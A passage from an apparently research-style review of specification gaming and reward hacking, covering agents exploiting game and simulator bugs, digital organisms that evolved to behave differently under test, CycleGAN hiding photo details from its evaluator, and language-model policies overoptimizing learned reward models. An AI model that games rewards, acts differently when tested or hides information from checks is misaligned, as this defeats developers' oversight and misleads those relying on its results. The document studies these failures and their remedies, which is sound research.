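The network didn't exploit the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, each of which began with the agent doing nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. Someone who watched only five games would have had about a one in five chance of missing the exploit. Finding it seems to have taken more than an hour of training, since none of the three training runs averaged more than 8,000 points at that mark. After five hours the runs averaged about 263,000, 17,000 and 5,000, so only one clearly shows the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms, and they presented the record score as a strength of their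 algorithm and did not try to repair the game.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a second exploit, in which the agent jumped off a platform when an enemy was right beside it, and the enemy followed it to its death. The two published accounts disagree about why this worked. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life but gained enough points for killing the enemy to earn another. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that the game failed to count the lost life. Depending on the account, the agent exploited either a loophole in the ordinary rules or a programming error. The researchers had made the behavior easier to learn by letting each training episode continue after the agent lost a life.

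A separate test environment can itself be exploited. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time, and wanted to stop mutations from making them replicate faster. His system moved each new mutant to an isolated environment, measured how fast it replicated there, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever those inputs appeared.

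Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication, which gave them a chance of passing the test and replicating faster afterward. Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The organisms were tiny programs shaped by mutation and selection, so they could behave differently under test without understanding what a test is.

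### NetHack and Minecraft

Two cases suggest opposite effects of capability on exploitation. In the first, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a NetHack agent that got a hallucinated monster to count as the Oracle. Hallucination in the game randomly changes how every monster on the screen looks at each step, so the agent only had to stay alive near a monster until it took on the Oracle's symbol.

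Earlier methods had missed this exploit, which fits an argument by Krakovna and colleagues. They say a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one ends up closer to what the designers wanted. But the new method differed in more than the strength of its search. Its rewards came from a language model's preferences, which may have happened to encourage the fighting and eating that led to the exploit.

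In Minecraft, a player normally makes an item by choosing it from a recipe book and placing its ingredients in a grid. Because of the glitch, the item can appear in the inventory if the player clicks it and closes the inventory before the grid fills. The reward program checked only whether the agent seemed to have the item, so a fake item could earn the reward. An agent with a fake crafting table could not go on to make a wooden pickaxe or almost any later item.

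Skill at real crafting could have protected the version trained on the opening minutes of human games. Suppose a fake table always earns 1 point. An honest attempt produces a real table half the time, which earns 1 point and gives the agent a chance q of earning another 10 with the tools it makes next. The honest attempt is worth 0.5 × (1 + 10q) points on average, so training favors it only when q is above 0.1. In the NetHack task, by contrast, meeting the Oracle was the whole goal, so an agent that faked the meeting gave up no later reward.

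The Minecraft result doesn't show that more generally capable models exploit less. The model that avoided the glitch was a specialist, while the one that exploited it had learned from a much broader set of videos. The specialist may also have avoided the glitch only because it rarely closed the recipe book too soon. Testing this would require showing both models the glitch and seeing whether the specialist still chose real tables.

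### Rendered images

A policy that takes images from a simulated camera as input could exploit flaws in those images. It might rely on a texture that only the target object has, a shadow that always falls the same way, or depth readings that lack a real sensor's noise. Published collections of surprising behavior include far fewer exploits of this kind than exploits of physics bugs.

A policy that exploits flaws in rendered images would probably go unnoticed. A simulated creature that shoots into the air looks wrong at once, but a policy that finds a cup by its unnaturally sharp shadow still picks up the cup. The problem would appear only with a real camera, where it would look like any other problem caused by differences between simulation and reality. To identify the cause, a researcher would have to change only the shadows and measure how much performance dropped. Developers who train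 with randomized textures try to prevent this kind of reliance without first showing that it occurs.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune found a similar shortcut when they inspected evolved networks that were meant to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks scored well but had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison had always come in strict alternation, so a network only had to do the opposite of what had worked last time. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order.

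The clearest example involving pixels comes from the game Pokémon Red. Peter Whidden wanted an agent to explore, so his program stored shrunken copies of past screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen didn't closely match any of them. The agent left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town, which had rippling water, moving flowers and people walking around. Four people who can each stand on any of ten squares can produce thousands of different screens, so the agent could keep collecting rewards without going anywhere. Whidden raised the amount of change needed for a screen to count as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

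The Pokémon case is closer to a reward fault than a rendering error, because the game drew its flowers and water correctly but the reward was based on pixel changes as a sign of travel. An agent that received only a list of the objects in view might have ignored the animations, though it could still have found other ways to change the list.

In another experiment, a policy exploited human judges' difficulty in seeing depth in a flat image. The judges watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

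An example from outside control tasks shows that networks can use details too faint for people to see. CycleGAN converts images from one style to another and back, such as an aerial photograph into a map and back into a photograph. Training rewards it when the map looks like a real map and the final photograph matches the original. Casey Chu and colleagues found that the network hid details of the photograph in the map as a faint pattern, including details that a map would normally leave out. In one case, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph, although that part of the map looked plain gray.

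A policy could in principle use equally faint patterns in a simulator's images. But CycleGAN is only an analogy, because it trained the two conversions together and created its own hidden signal. A policy that learns from a fixed simulator can use only the patterns that the renderer already produces, and those patterns may contain no information useful for the task.

### What anecdotes can show

These cases span three decades and involve artificial evolution, reinforcement learning and supervised training on images, so exploits are unlikely to be peculiar to one algorithm. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on their field's mailing lists, received 90, and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues combined 16 new firsthand accounts with 10 from publications and interviews. Krakovna and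 colleagues had gathered about 60 examples by 2020, partly from existing lists. Some stories, such as the one about the robot hand, appear in more than one collection, so the totals can't be added.

None of these collections counts the training runs in which nothing unusual happened, so we can't tell whether thirty exploits came from a hundred runs or a million. Researchers are also more likely to publish amusing failures than normal behavior. For example, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* by Sims includes a reel of "bloopers" in which the creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

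The collections may also miss many exploits. The StarCraft team saw rising rewards and believed that training was working, and Feldt might have accepted the braking software if its scores had improved more slowly. People are least likely to notice exploits that look like ordinary competence, and those may matter most to someone who wants to use the policy.

Dharna and colleagues conclude from their cases that constraints become less dependable as optimizers become more capable. NetHack and box surfing fit that conclusion, but the braking software and the StarCraft agents show that some exploits are easier to learn than the task. Hardly any of the cases compare weaker and stronger learners on the same flaw, and even the NetHack and Minecraft comparisons changed other factors besides capability. Researchers may also run their strongest learners more often and study the results more closely,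 which would produce more reports of exploits by strong learners even if weak ones exploited flaws just as often.

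## Exploits of learned simulators

A learned simulator's errors, unlike a physics engine's, depend on what its training recordings contain. The simulator may be accurate in familiar situations and badly wrong in others, and training a policy does not by itself keep the policy in the familiar ones.

### Fireballs in a learned version of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a policy inside a learned copy of a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. The procedure had six steps:

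1. An agent acting at random played 10,000 games, which the researchers recorded.
2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, M, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones, the player's action and its own memory of the game so far. It also learned to predict whether the player would die.
4. M then replaced the game. The policy chose an action, M predicted the result, and that prediction became the policy's next observation, until M predicted death. A simulated run of this kind is a rollout.
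5. An evolutionary search adjusted the policy to survive as long as possible in these rollouts.
6. The researchers tested the finished policy in the real game.

In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the policy moved in a way that made it fade, which doesn't happen in the real game. The learned simulator, M, had only roughly learned how events follow one another in random play, and it couldn't even keep the number of monsters constant. The policy also received M's memory as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine. The search for a better policy could therefore favor movements for their effect on that memory. The policy had only 1,088 parameters, so even a small network can exploit a learned simulator.

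Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. M predicts several possible next frames with a probability for each, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program picks among them. Raising the temperature makes a trick less reliable if it depends on one particular response from M.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in real Doom |
|---|---|---|
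| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real Doom game. The policy trained in the simulator at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the simulator, because the added randomness had made the simulator harder. At 1.30, the simulator was so hard that the policy learned less.

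The result at 0.10 and the vanishing fireballs have different causes. With so little randomness, M never switched from frames without fireballs to frames with them, so the monsters didn't fire regardless of what the player did. Nearly any policy would have scored almost perfectly, so the policy had nothing to learn from training.

Scores in the learned simulator fell steadily as the temperature rose, so only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was the best setting. Domain randomization applies a similar idea to hand-written simulators.

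### How small errors grow

Since each prediction becomes the input for the next one, errors build up over a rollout. Suppose every step adds an error of at most e, and the simulator multiplies any existing error by L. After h steps, the error is at most

e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

With e = 0.01 and 100 steps, this comes to 0.2 if L is 0.95, 1 if L is 1, and about 26 if L is 1.05. All three simulators would look equally accurate in a one-step prediction test.

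Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a limit on how far such errors can move a policy's return when the real environment and the simulator involve no chance:

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)) ]

Here ε_rew is the largest error in any predicted reward, and ε_dyn is the largest error in any predicted next state. L_f, L_r and L_π are the most that the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change per unit of change in their inputs. The formula holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, which keeps errors from growing faster than the discount γ shrinks their effect. A policy that reacts sharply to small differences has a large L_π, so the same simulator's estimate of its return could be further off. The limit held in all 525 numerical tests, but it was typically about 65 times larger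 than the actual difference.

Some errors in a learned simulator affect the return far more than others. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) compared video from learned simulators of Atari games with real play that used the same actions. In an example from Seaquest, a submarine game, correcting three transitions around a reward removed almost all the error in the return, while correcting three random ones removed little. The transitions around the reward didn't look wrong, so someone watching the generated video could easily miss the errors.

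Training a policy makes these errors worse by steering it toward states where the network's predictions are too favorable. Predictions can be this wrong where there are few recorded examples to constrain them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that a policy learning by trial and error in the real environment would soon discover the mistake, but a policy trained only in the simulator would not.

### A recording without falls

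Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested the Robotic World Model, a published learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Its developers had released a trained version of the simulator and a recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, in which the robot never falls. Singh trained new simulators on the recording, trained policies inside them, and then ran the policies in a MuJoCo model of the robot.

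Policies from three of these rebuilt simulators fell in all 80 of their MuJoCo episodes, although at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes inside the simulators had ended in a fall. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a real fall, the simulators predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 percent of cases. If a simulator almost never predicts a fall, training in it does not penalize a policy for moving in ways that would topple the real robot.

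The failing policies had simulated returns of 3.79 to 5.13. A policy trained in the released simulator had a simulated return of 2.07 but fell in just 10 percent of its MuJoCo episodes (later policies from the same simulator fell more often). The comparison is rough because the returns come from different simulators, and the rebuilt ones lacked the released version's penalty for uncertain predictions. Still, choosing the policy with the highest simulated return would have meant choosing one that always fell.

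Singh also found that the states and commands of the failing policies were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded training data as those of the developers' own walking policy. For the policy from the released simulator, the ratio was 1.9.

Training on a larger and more varied set of examples did not solve the problem when Singh tried it. Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, some from failing policies, and trained new simulators on them. One predicted the robot's motion in MuJoCo more accurately than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead, but the developers' walking policy fell in 39 percent of its simulated episodes, compared with none in the released simulator. Singh attributes this partly to mistakes in the new simulators' design, including too little training.

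In the last experiment, Singh made small changes to the released simulator by briefly training copies of it on MuJoCo data. All 18 copies tested predicted MuJoCo better than the original at 1 and 8 steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced failing policies. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause such failures. Only two of the 18 copies were more accurate than the original at 100 steps, the length of the rollouts used to train the policies. The failing policies also did not necessarily exploit flaws in the simulator. Some may have learned badly, and in 3 of the 40 training runs the policy broke down altogether.

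A more useful check was to run the developers' walking policy inside each simulator. The better it followed its commands there, the better newly trained policies tended to walk in MuJoCo, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But a team building its first simulator may not have a working policy to run. The check may also have measured only how much each copy differed from the released simulator.

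The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. All its data are simulated, and Singh built the MuJoCo model by hand. The audit varied the simulator but kept the policy training method nearly the same, so it can't show whether stronger policies would have exploited the simulators more.

### Heroes that stopped fighting

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) followed the same policy through further training in a game where two teams of five heroes fight over towers. Kieto built a learned simulator that tracks all 206 units and used it to train the policy to control one team in rollouts of 1,400 time steps. After every update, the policy played real games against the game's built-in opponent. These games didn't train the policy directly, but the policy's real games supplied fresh data for the simulator.

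In two long runs, the policy improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games, then dropped to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. This kept happening, and Kieto had to reset the runs nine times in total. The policy was learning to stop fighting, so its heroes killed fewer opponents and died less often, and games ran to the time limit.

The simulator gave too many experience points for safe activities, and Kieto's reward also penalized deaths, so avoiding fights scored well. The exploit therefore combined a simulator flaw with a questionable choice of reward.

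None of Kieto's measurements inside the simulator tracked the collapse. Simulated reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, while real kills correlated with them at 0.84. A little more training, if that counts as more capability, made this policy much worse at the real game, although the simulator was also changing during the runs.

Retraining on fresh games improved the simulator. On the final policy's own games, the original simulator predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as actually happened, and the retrained one predicted 1.16 times as many. To test how this affected policy training, Kieto froze both simulators and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy initially won 53 percent of its real games. After 40 more updates, it won 49 percent when trained in the original simulator and 58 percent when trained in the retrained one.

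However, retraining alone didn't stop the collapses, since both collapsing runs already included it. In separate tests, removing the penalty for deaths delayed the collapse by about ten updates, and a KL penalty, which kept the policy close to its starting version, prevented it. Kieto then added both changes to the full procedure, but tied the KL penalty to the version that had done best in real games. The policy won 70 percent of 600 real games from one side of the map but none from the other, where the game's own policy also loses every game against itself. Each of these tests used a single run, so the results may partly reflect luck.

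The final policy still reflected errors in the simulator. Simulated heroes died only 42 percent as often as real ones, and the policy played recklessly in the real game, losing 3.3 heroes for each one it killed. The simulator also rarely reproduced stuns, which briefly disable a hero, and the policy seldom used them to set up a kill. Kieto infers that a policy learns only the parts of a game its simulator represents well. Testing this would require improving one part, such as the stuns, and checking whether the policy's play changes to match.

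### Limiting where the policy can go

One remedy is to keep rollouts short. Each starts from a recorded real state and lasts only 15 to 20 steps in many current methods, which gives errors little time to grow and the policy little time to reach unfamiliar states. The theoretical safe horizon also supports short rollouts. But consequences after a rollout ends still matter, so these methods usually train another network to estimate them, whose estimates can also be wrong.

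*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) combines short rollouts with constant replanning. A policy proposes five action sequences, and the planner adjusts each one to increase its predicted return. The agent takes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again. Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation on one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum. Predicted and actual returns differed little, which they attribute to the 15-step horizon and the replanning.

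This is only weak evidence about capable policies, because the agent averaged 147 points on a task with a maximum of 1,000. In tests of another version on different tasks, planning further ahead sometimes lowered the real score, as it did in *HaM-World*.

Another common remedy is an uncertainty penalty. Developers train several networks on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ, since they tend to disagree most where data is scarce. The policy then trains on

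adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A stricter method, MOReL, sends the policy to a dead-end state whenever it tries a transition that is too uncertain. The right threshold is hard to find. As *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out, a strict one throws away useful simulated experience and a loose one lets in states that the simulator can't predict.

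Disagreement is better at showing where errors are larger than at showing how large they are. In Singh's audit, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error after 100 steps. But only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with about 68 percent for a well-calibrated estimate. Networks trained on the same recording may also make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the penalty stays small.

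A penalty can also create a new way to score well without doing the task. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step but incurs a penalty of 1.5. The policy loses half a point with each step, so its best option is to end the episode at once. This happened in one of the simulators that Singh trained on 6 million transitions, where simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. In one of the rebuilt simulators, a penalty for disagreement produced one policy that stood still and another that always fell.

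Spieler and Behnke also used an uncertainty penalty in some versions of their planner. When they removed it on four tasks, the average score fell slightly on three, and the success rate rose from 67 to 100 percent on the fourth. With only three trained agents per task, these differences could be due to chance.

### Correcting the simulator

The remaining approach is to repair the simulator with new data. Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating their whole procedure for harder tasks, using games played by each improved policy to train the next version of the simulator. A fireball that kept coming in the real game would become a training example. However, the policy has to try its exploit in the real environment first, which is harmless in Doom but could damage a robot.

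*Rollback* (2026) describes this kind of retraining for robot tasks. Before retraining, the simulator moved a curling stone that had already come to rest, which changed the score of the simulated shot, so the policy learned from a wrong score. Retraining the simulator on the policy's real attempts reduced the average image error on 64 episodes by about a third. Those episodes were in the simulator's training data, so the test doesn't show how well it would predict new ones.

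Retraining this way corrects errors only after a policy has run into them. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, instead look for them deliberately. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy π to make the simulator's estimate of its return as wrong as possible, and the other chooses the simulator to keep that error small:

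min over simulators of [ max over π of | J_real(π) − J_sim(π) | ]

Searching all policies for the worst one is impractical, so Dann and colleagues replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. An exploring policy acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's error. They prove that the worst gap in return is at most a constant times the highest total reward this explorer could receive. The constant depends on the discount factor and on how sharply returns change between nearby states. In practice, another network estimates the errors, the explorer collects data where they are large, the simulator trains on that data, and the cycle repeats.

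On five control tasks, the starting data contained few examples of difficult events such as collisions with the ground. The method reduced the prediction error for these events by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training on that data. Some of that gain may come simply from having new data, which the ordinary simulators didn't get.

A second experiment was fairer because both methods could use a million steps in the real environment, which was itself a physics engine. The comparison method collected its data with a policy that pursued the task's normal reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. The policies trained in Dann and colleagues' simulators came close to the best possible real return on all four tasks, while those trained in the comparison simulators failed on three.

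However, the explorer and the final policies used the same learning algorithm, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the final policy were much more capable than the explorer. Such a policy might reach states with large errors that the explorer never found. The theorem rules this out only if the explorer comes close to the highest possible total, which is hard to confirm when the simulator is complicated.

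## Reinforcement learning experiments that vary the policy's capability

A direct test of whether more capable policies exploit simulator flaws more would keep one flawed simulator fixed, vary only the policy's capability, and measure both simulated and true return. Few published experiments do all of this. Recent experiments more often vary the simulator, as Singh did with the walking robot. The closest experiments either vary capability under a faulty reward or compare policies that also differ in other ways.

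### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues tested their nine faulty rewards in the game River Raid and in simulators of road traffic, the blood sugar of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and an epidemic in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. The table shows how true return changed as they enlarged the policy's network.

| Simulator | Fault in the reward | Did true return fall in larger networks? |
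|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Yes, abruptly |
| River Raid | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | No |
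| River Raid | Survival without shooting replaces game score | No |
| Blood sugar | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, without a sharp change |

In one of the abrupt cases, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars that have to join a highway from a ramp, while simulated human drivers control the rest of the traffic. Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes, but the training reward was the average speed of all the cars. Policies with small networks merged, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

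Suppose 20 cars each have 15 kilometers to go, and one of them is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 average 90 kilometers per hour and arrive in 10 minutes. If it stops, the other 19 average 100 and arrive in 9 minutes, and the average speed of all 20 rises to 95. But if the stopped car takes an hour to arrive, the average commute rises to about 11.6 minutes.

The fault here is in the reward, not the traffic simulator. A real car that stopped on a ramp would have the same effect, so a more accurate simulator would not help. The other eight cases are also faults in the reward.

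The bug that holds the plane still in River Raid is the one simulator flaw in the experiment. Pan and colleagues mention only that some of the agents exploited it. Neither their main results nor their appendix shows how its use varied with network size, and larger networks did not have lower true return under that reward. The bug is therefore no evidence for or against an effect of capability on the exploitation of simulator flaws.

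Whether a lower true return means worse behavior also depends on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed much sign of trouble, and this kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Their true return fell because Pan and colleagues counted early restrictions as politically damaging. In the diabetes simulator, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, so they did worse on the true reward, which measured the patient's expected costs.

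Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability, each in one simulator. In River Raid, under the reward that penalized jerky movement too little, longer training first raised true return and then lowered it. Larger networks had not lowered it under the same reward, so the result can depend on which kind of capability increases. Finer control over the cars lowered true return in the traffic simulator, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the epidemic simulator. But neither change clearly raised the reward that the agents trained on, so these agents did not become more capable if capability means skill at finding high-scoring behavior.

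Most of the faulty rewards would have looked reasonable to a developer. Pan and colleagues ran 30 attempts per policy and found that the training reward usually had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, early in training and at the end. Among the cases they tested, the correlation was negative only in the merging task that rewarded average speed. A high correlation early in training therefore doesn't rule out a later fall in true reward.

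### Sliding along walls

Habitat is a simulator in which agents move through 3D scans of real buildings. By default, an agent that hits a wall slides along it, as characters do in many video games, whereas a real robot stops. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that agents had learned to exploit this to cut corners. They scored navigation by

SPL = average of S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

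where S is 1 if the agent reached its goal and 0 if it didn't, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the agent's own path. Habitat measured each step of that path as a straight line from start to finish. An agent that slid around a corner could therefore get credit for a path through the wall, which might even be shorter than the shortest possible real one.

Kadian and colleagues scanned a room, ran nine agents both in the scan and on a wheeled robot in the room itself, and calculated how well the simulated scores correlated with the real ones. With sliding, all but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation was only 0.18 for success and 0.60 for SPL. After the researchers disabled sliding in the test simulator, it rose to 0.84 and 0.88. The number of pairs of agents that the simulator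 ranked in the wrong order by SPL fell from 9 of 36 to 5. (They chose this setting after trying 22 combinations of sliding and random movement errors on the same nine agents, so the correlation might be somewhat lower for new agents.)

This shows that a single flaw can hide real differences between policies. It doesn't show whether stronger policies exploit the flaw more, because all nine agents had the same network design and trained for 500 million steps. Training with sliding didn't always hurt real-world performance. Among the agents that navigated by color images alone, the one trained with sliding had a real-world SPL of 0.61, compared with 0.33 and 0.44 for two trained without it. Those two had also trained with random movement errors, so sliding may not explain the difference.

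*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) compared agents of very different strength in Habitat. Each agent trained for 500 million steps to find the place shown in a photograph. The weakest agent's network processed the photograph and the current view separately, while a stronger agent's network processed them together. The strongest agent started with a vision network that had already learned to estimate the position of one image relative to another.

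| Agent | Success with sliding in training and test | Success with sliding in training only | Success without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 13.8% | Not reported | 12.8% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 54.6% | 31.7% |
| Strongest | 90.5% | 59.5% | 81.7% |

The middle column is a better test of how much each agent depended on the flaw than a comparison of the first and last columns. For the middle column, Monaci and colleagues turned off sliding for policies that had trained with it. Success fell by 29 points for the middle agent and 31 for the strongest, so the two relied on the flaw about equally, though the strongest still succeeded slightly more often without it. The weakest agent could lose at most 14 points because it rarely reached the goal even with sliding. Comparing the first and last columns understates the strongest agent's dependence, because those policies trained separately and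 the strongest agent learned a different way to navigate when sliding wasn't available.

When tested without sliding, the middle agent also did much better if it had trained with sliding, and further training without sliding raised its success rate to 65.7 percent. Monaci and colleagues suspect that agents trained only without sliding kept getting stuck on walls and rarely saw the goal, so they had little chance to learn to recognize it. A flaw that inflates scores can thus also help a policy learn a real skill. These comparisons were all in simulation, with Habitat without sliding standing in for the real world.

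### Longer training and simpler physics

In *Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022), policies with more training did better at steering a real four-legged robot through buildings. If longer training mainly taught policies to exploit simulator errors, they should have done worse. But these policies had also trained in a different kind of simulator from the others. The study used a detailed simulator, which calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times per second, and a simple one, which moved the robot once per second to where its commands would take it, or left it in place if it would have hit something.

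The simple simulator ran much faster, so its policies trained for about 500 million steps in three days, while policies in the detailed one trained for about 50 million in seven. On a real Spot robot, the policies from the simple simulator succeeded in all 15 attempts, while those from two detailed simulators succeeded in 40 percent and about 67 percent of attempts. The policies from the detailed simulators often got stuck near obstacles. Those trained in the detailed version of Habitat came too close to an obstacle about 41 times per attempt, compared with 3 times for those trained in the simple version.

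Truong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the tenfold increase in experience and partly to overfitting, since the policies from the detailed simulators had adapted to simulated physics that doesn't match any real robot's. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also favored the simple simulator because Spot's built-in software handles walking, so the policy only had to choose a direction and speed. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that handling objects or learning to walk would need detailed physics.

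In *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) kept the network size fixed and moved trained policies to other simulators of the same task. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 200 points. They repeated the training 100 times with each of two learning methods, PPO and DQN. PPO policies trained in the Bullet simulator averaged 195 points there but only 25 and 13 in two others. DQN policies trained in Bullet averaged 93 there and 10 and 6 in the others.

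PPO, the better learner, lost about twice as many points as the other method when the policies were moved to new simulators, but it still scored higher there. It therefore looks worse only if the methods are compared by the size of the drop. Neither method necessarily exploited a simulator flaw, since a policy can also fail in a new simulator because it was tuned to the forces and timing of the one it trained in.

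### Learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied policy size more directly, although they studied a faulty reward rather than a faulty simulator. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true return. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, and used the smaller models' scores to train the policies, which were language models learning to follow instructions.

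Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting version. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in true return closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The slope of this curve is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). True return rises up to that point and falls beyond it, while the score that the policy trains on keeps rising.

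In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true return peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although they had expected the larger policy to peak sooner. The gap between training score and true return was also almost the same for both policies. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training. The result was similar with a much larger reward model, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

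The amount of optimization that helps depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. In a simplified model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the average gain in true return is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of human comparisons in the data, σ is the spread of the true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit. More data raises it only slowly: increasing 2pM from a thousand to a million lifts the limit by about 41 percent. The policy's size doesn't appear in the formula.

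Later experiments partly support Gao and colleagues' findings. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to answer medical questions. A weak language model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of three stronger models checked its grades. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected about 39 percent of a policy's newly gained credit. By the end, the share had risen by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The problem worsened with longer training but not with larger networks. When a stronger model graded the 7-billion-parameter policy, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent throughout training.

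In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did find an effect of policy size. They trained story-writing policies on the preferences of a judge with 4 billion parameters and had a larger model rate the results. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, ratings for the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, peaked around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and two smaller ones peaked near the end, at about step 460. The largest policy still reached the highest peak. With a judge that gave its verdict directly, the largest policy kept improving until about step 450.

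The two results are compatible in principle, because Gao and colleagues measured the peak's position in KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps. A larger policy that changes more per step could peak after fewer steps but at the same divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, however, the larger policy changed less per step.

Smaller models can also exploit flaws more than larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. In *SpecBench* (2026) and *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), more capable or larger language models hacked their rewards less, but still did so.

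### Abrupt changes

Pan and colleagues call the four sudden drops in their experiment phase transitions, and they warn that nobody could predict them by extending the trend from smaller networks. In the highway example, merging and stopping are separate strategies with little in between, so a policy's true return changes abruptly when it switches from one to the other. A drop can also look sharper than it is if researchers test only a few network sizes. For the cases with a problem, Pan and colleagues had between 10 and 23 policies that they could clearly classify as acceptable or problematic.

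They also tried to detect bad policies without measuring true return. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller trusted policy, which had four hidden units in the highway example. Each of the three detectors they report failed on at least one of five tasks, giving a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one less than 60 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent.

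The decline was more predictable under learned reward models. Gao and colleagues fitted a similar formula to best-of-n sampling with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They caution that such formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. *SimHack* (2026) presents a method that uses reference training runs to learn when reward hacking becomes detectable. The method then predicted how the onset would shift in runs with other model sizes and learning rates. A sudden change can therefore be predictable, at least with data from similar runs.

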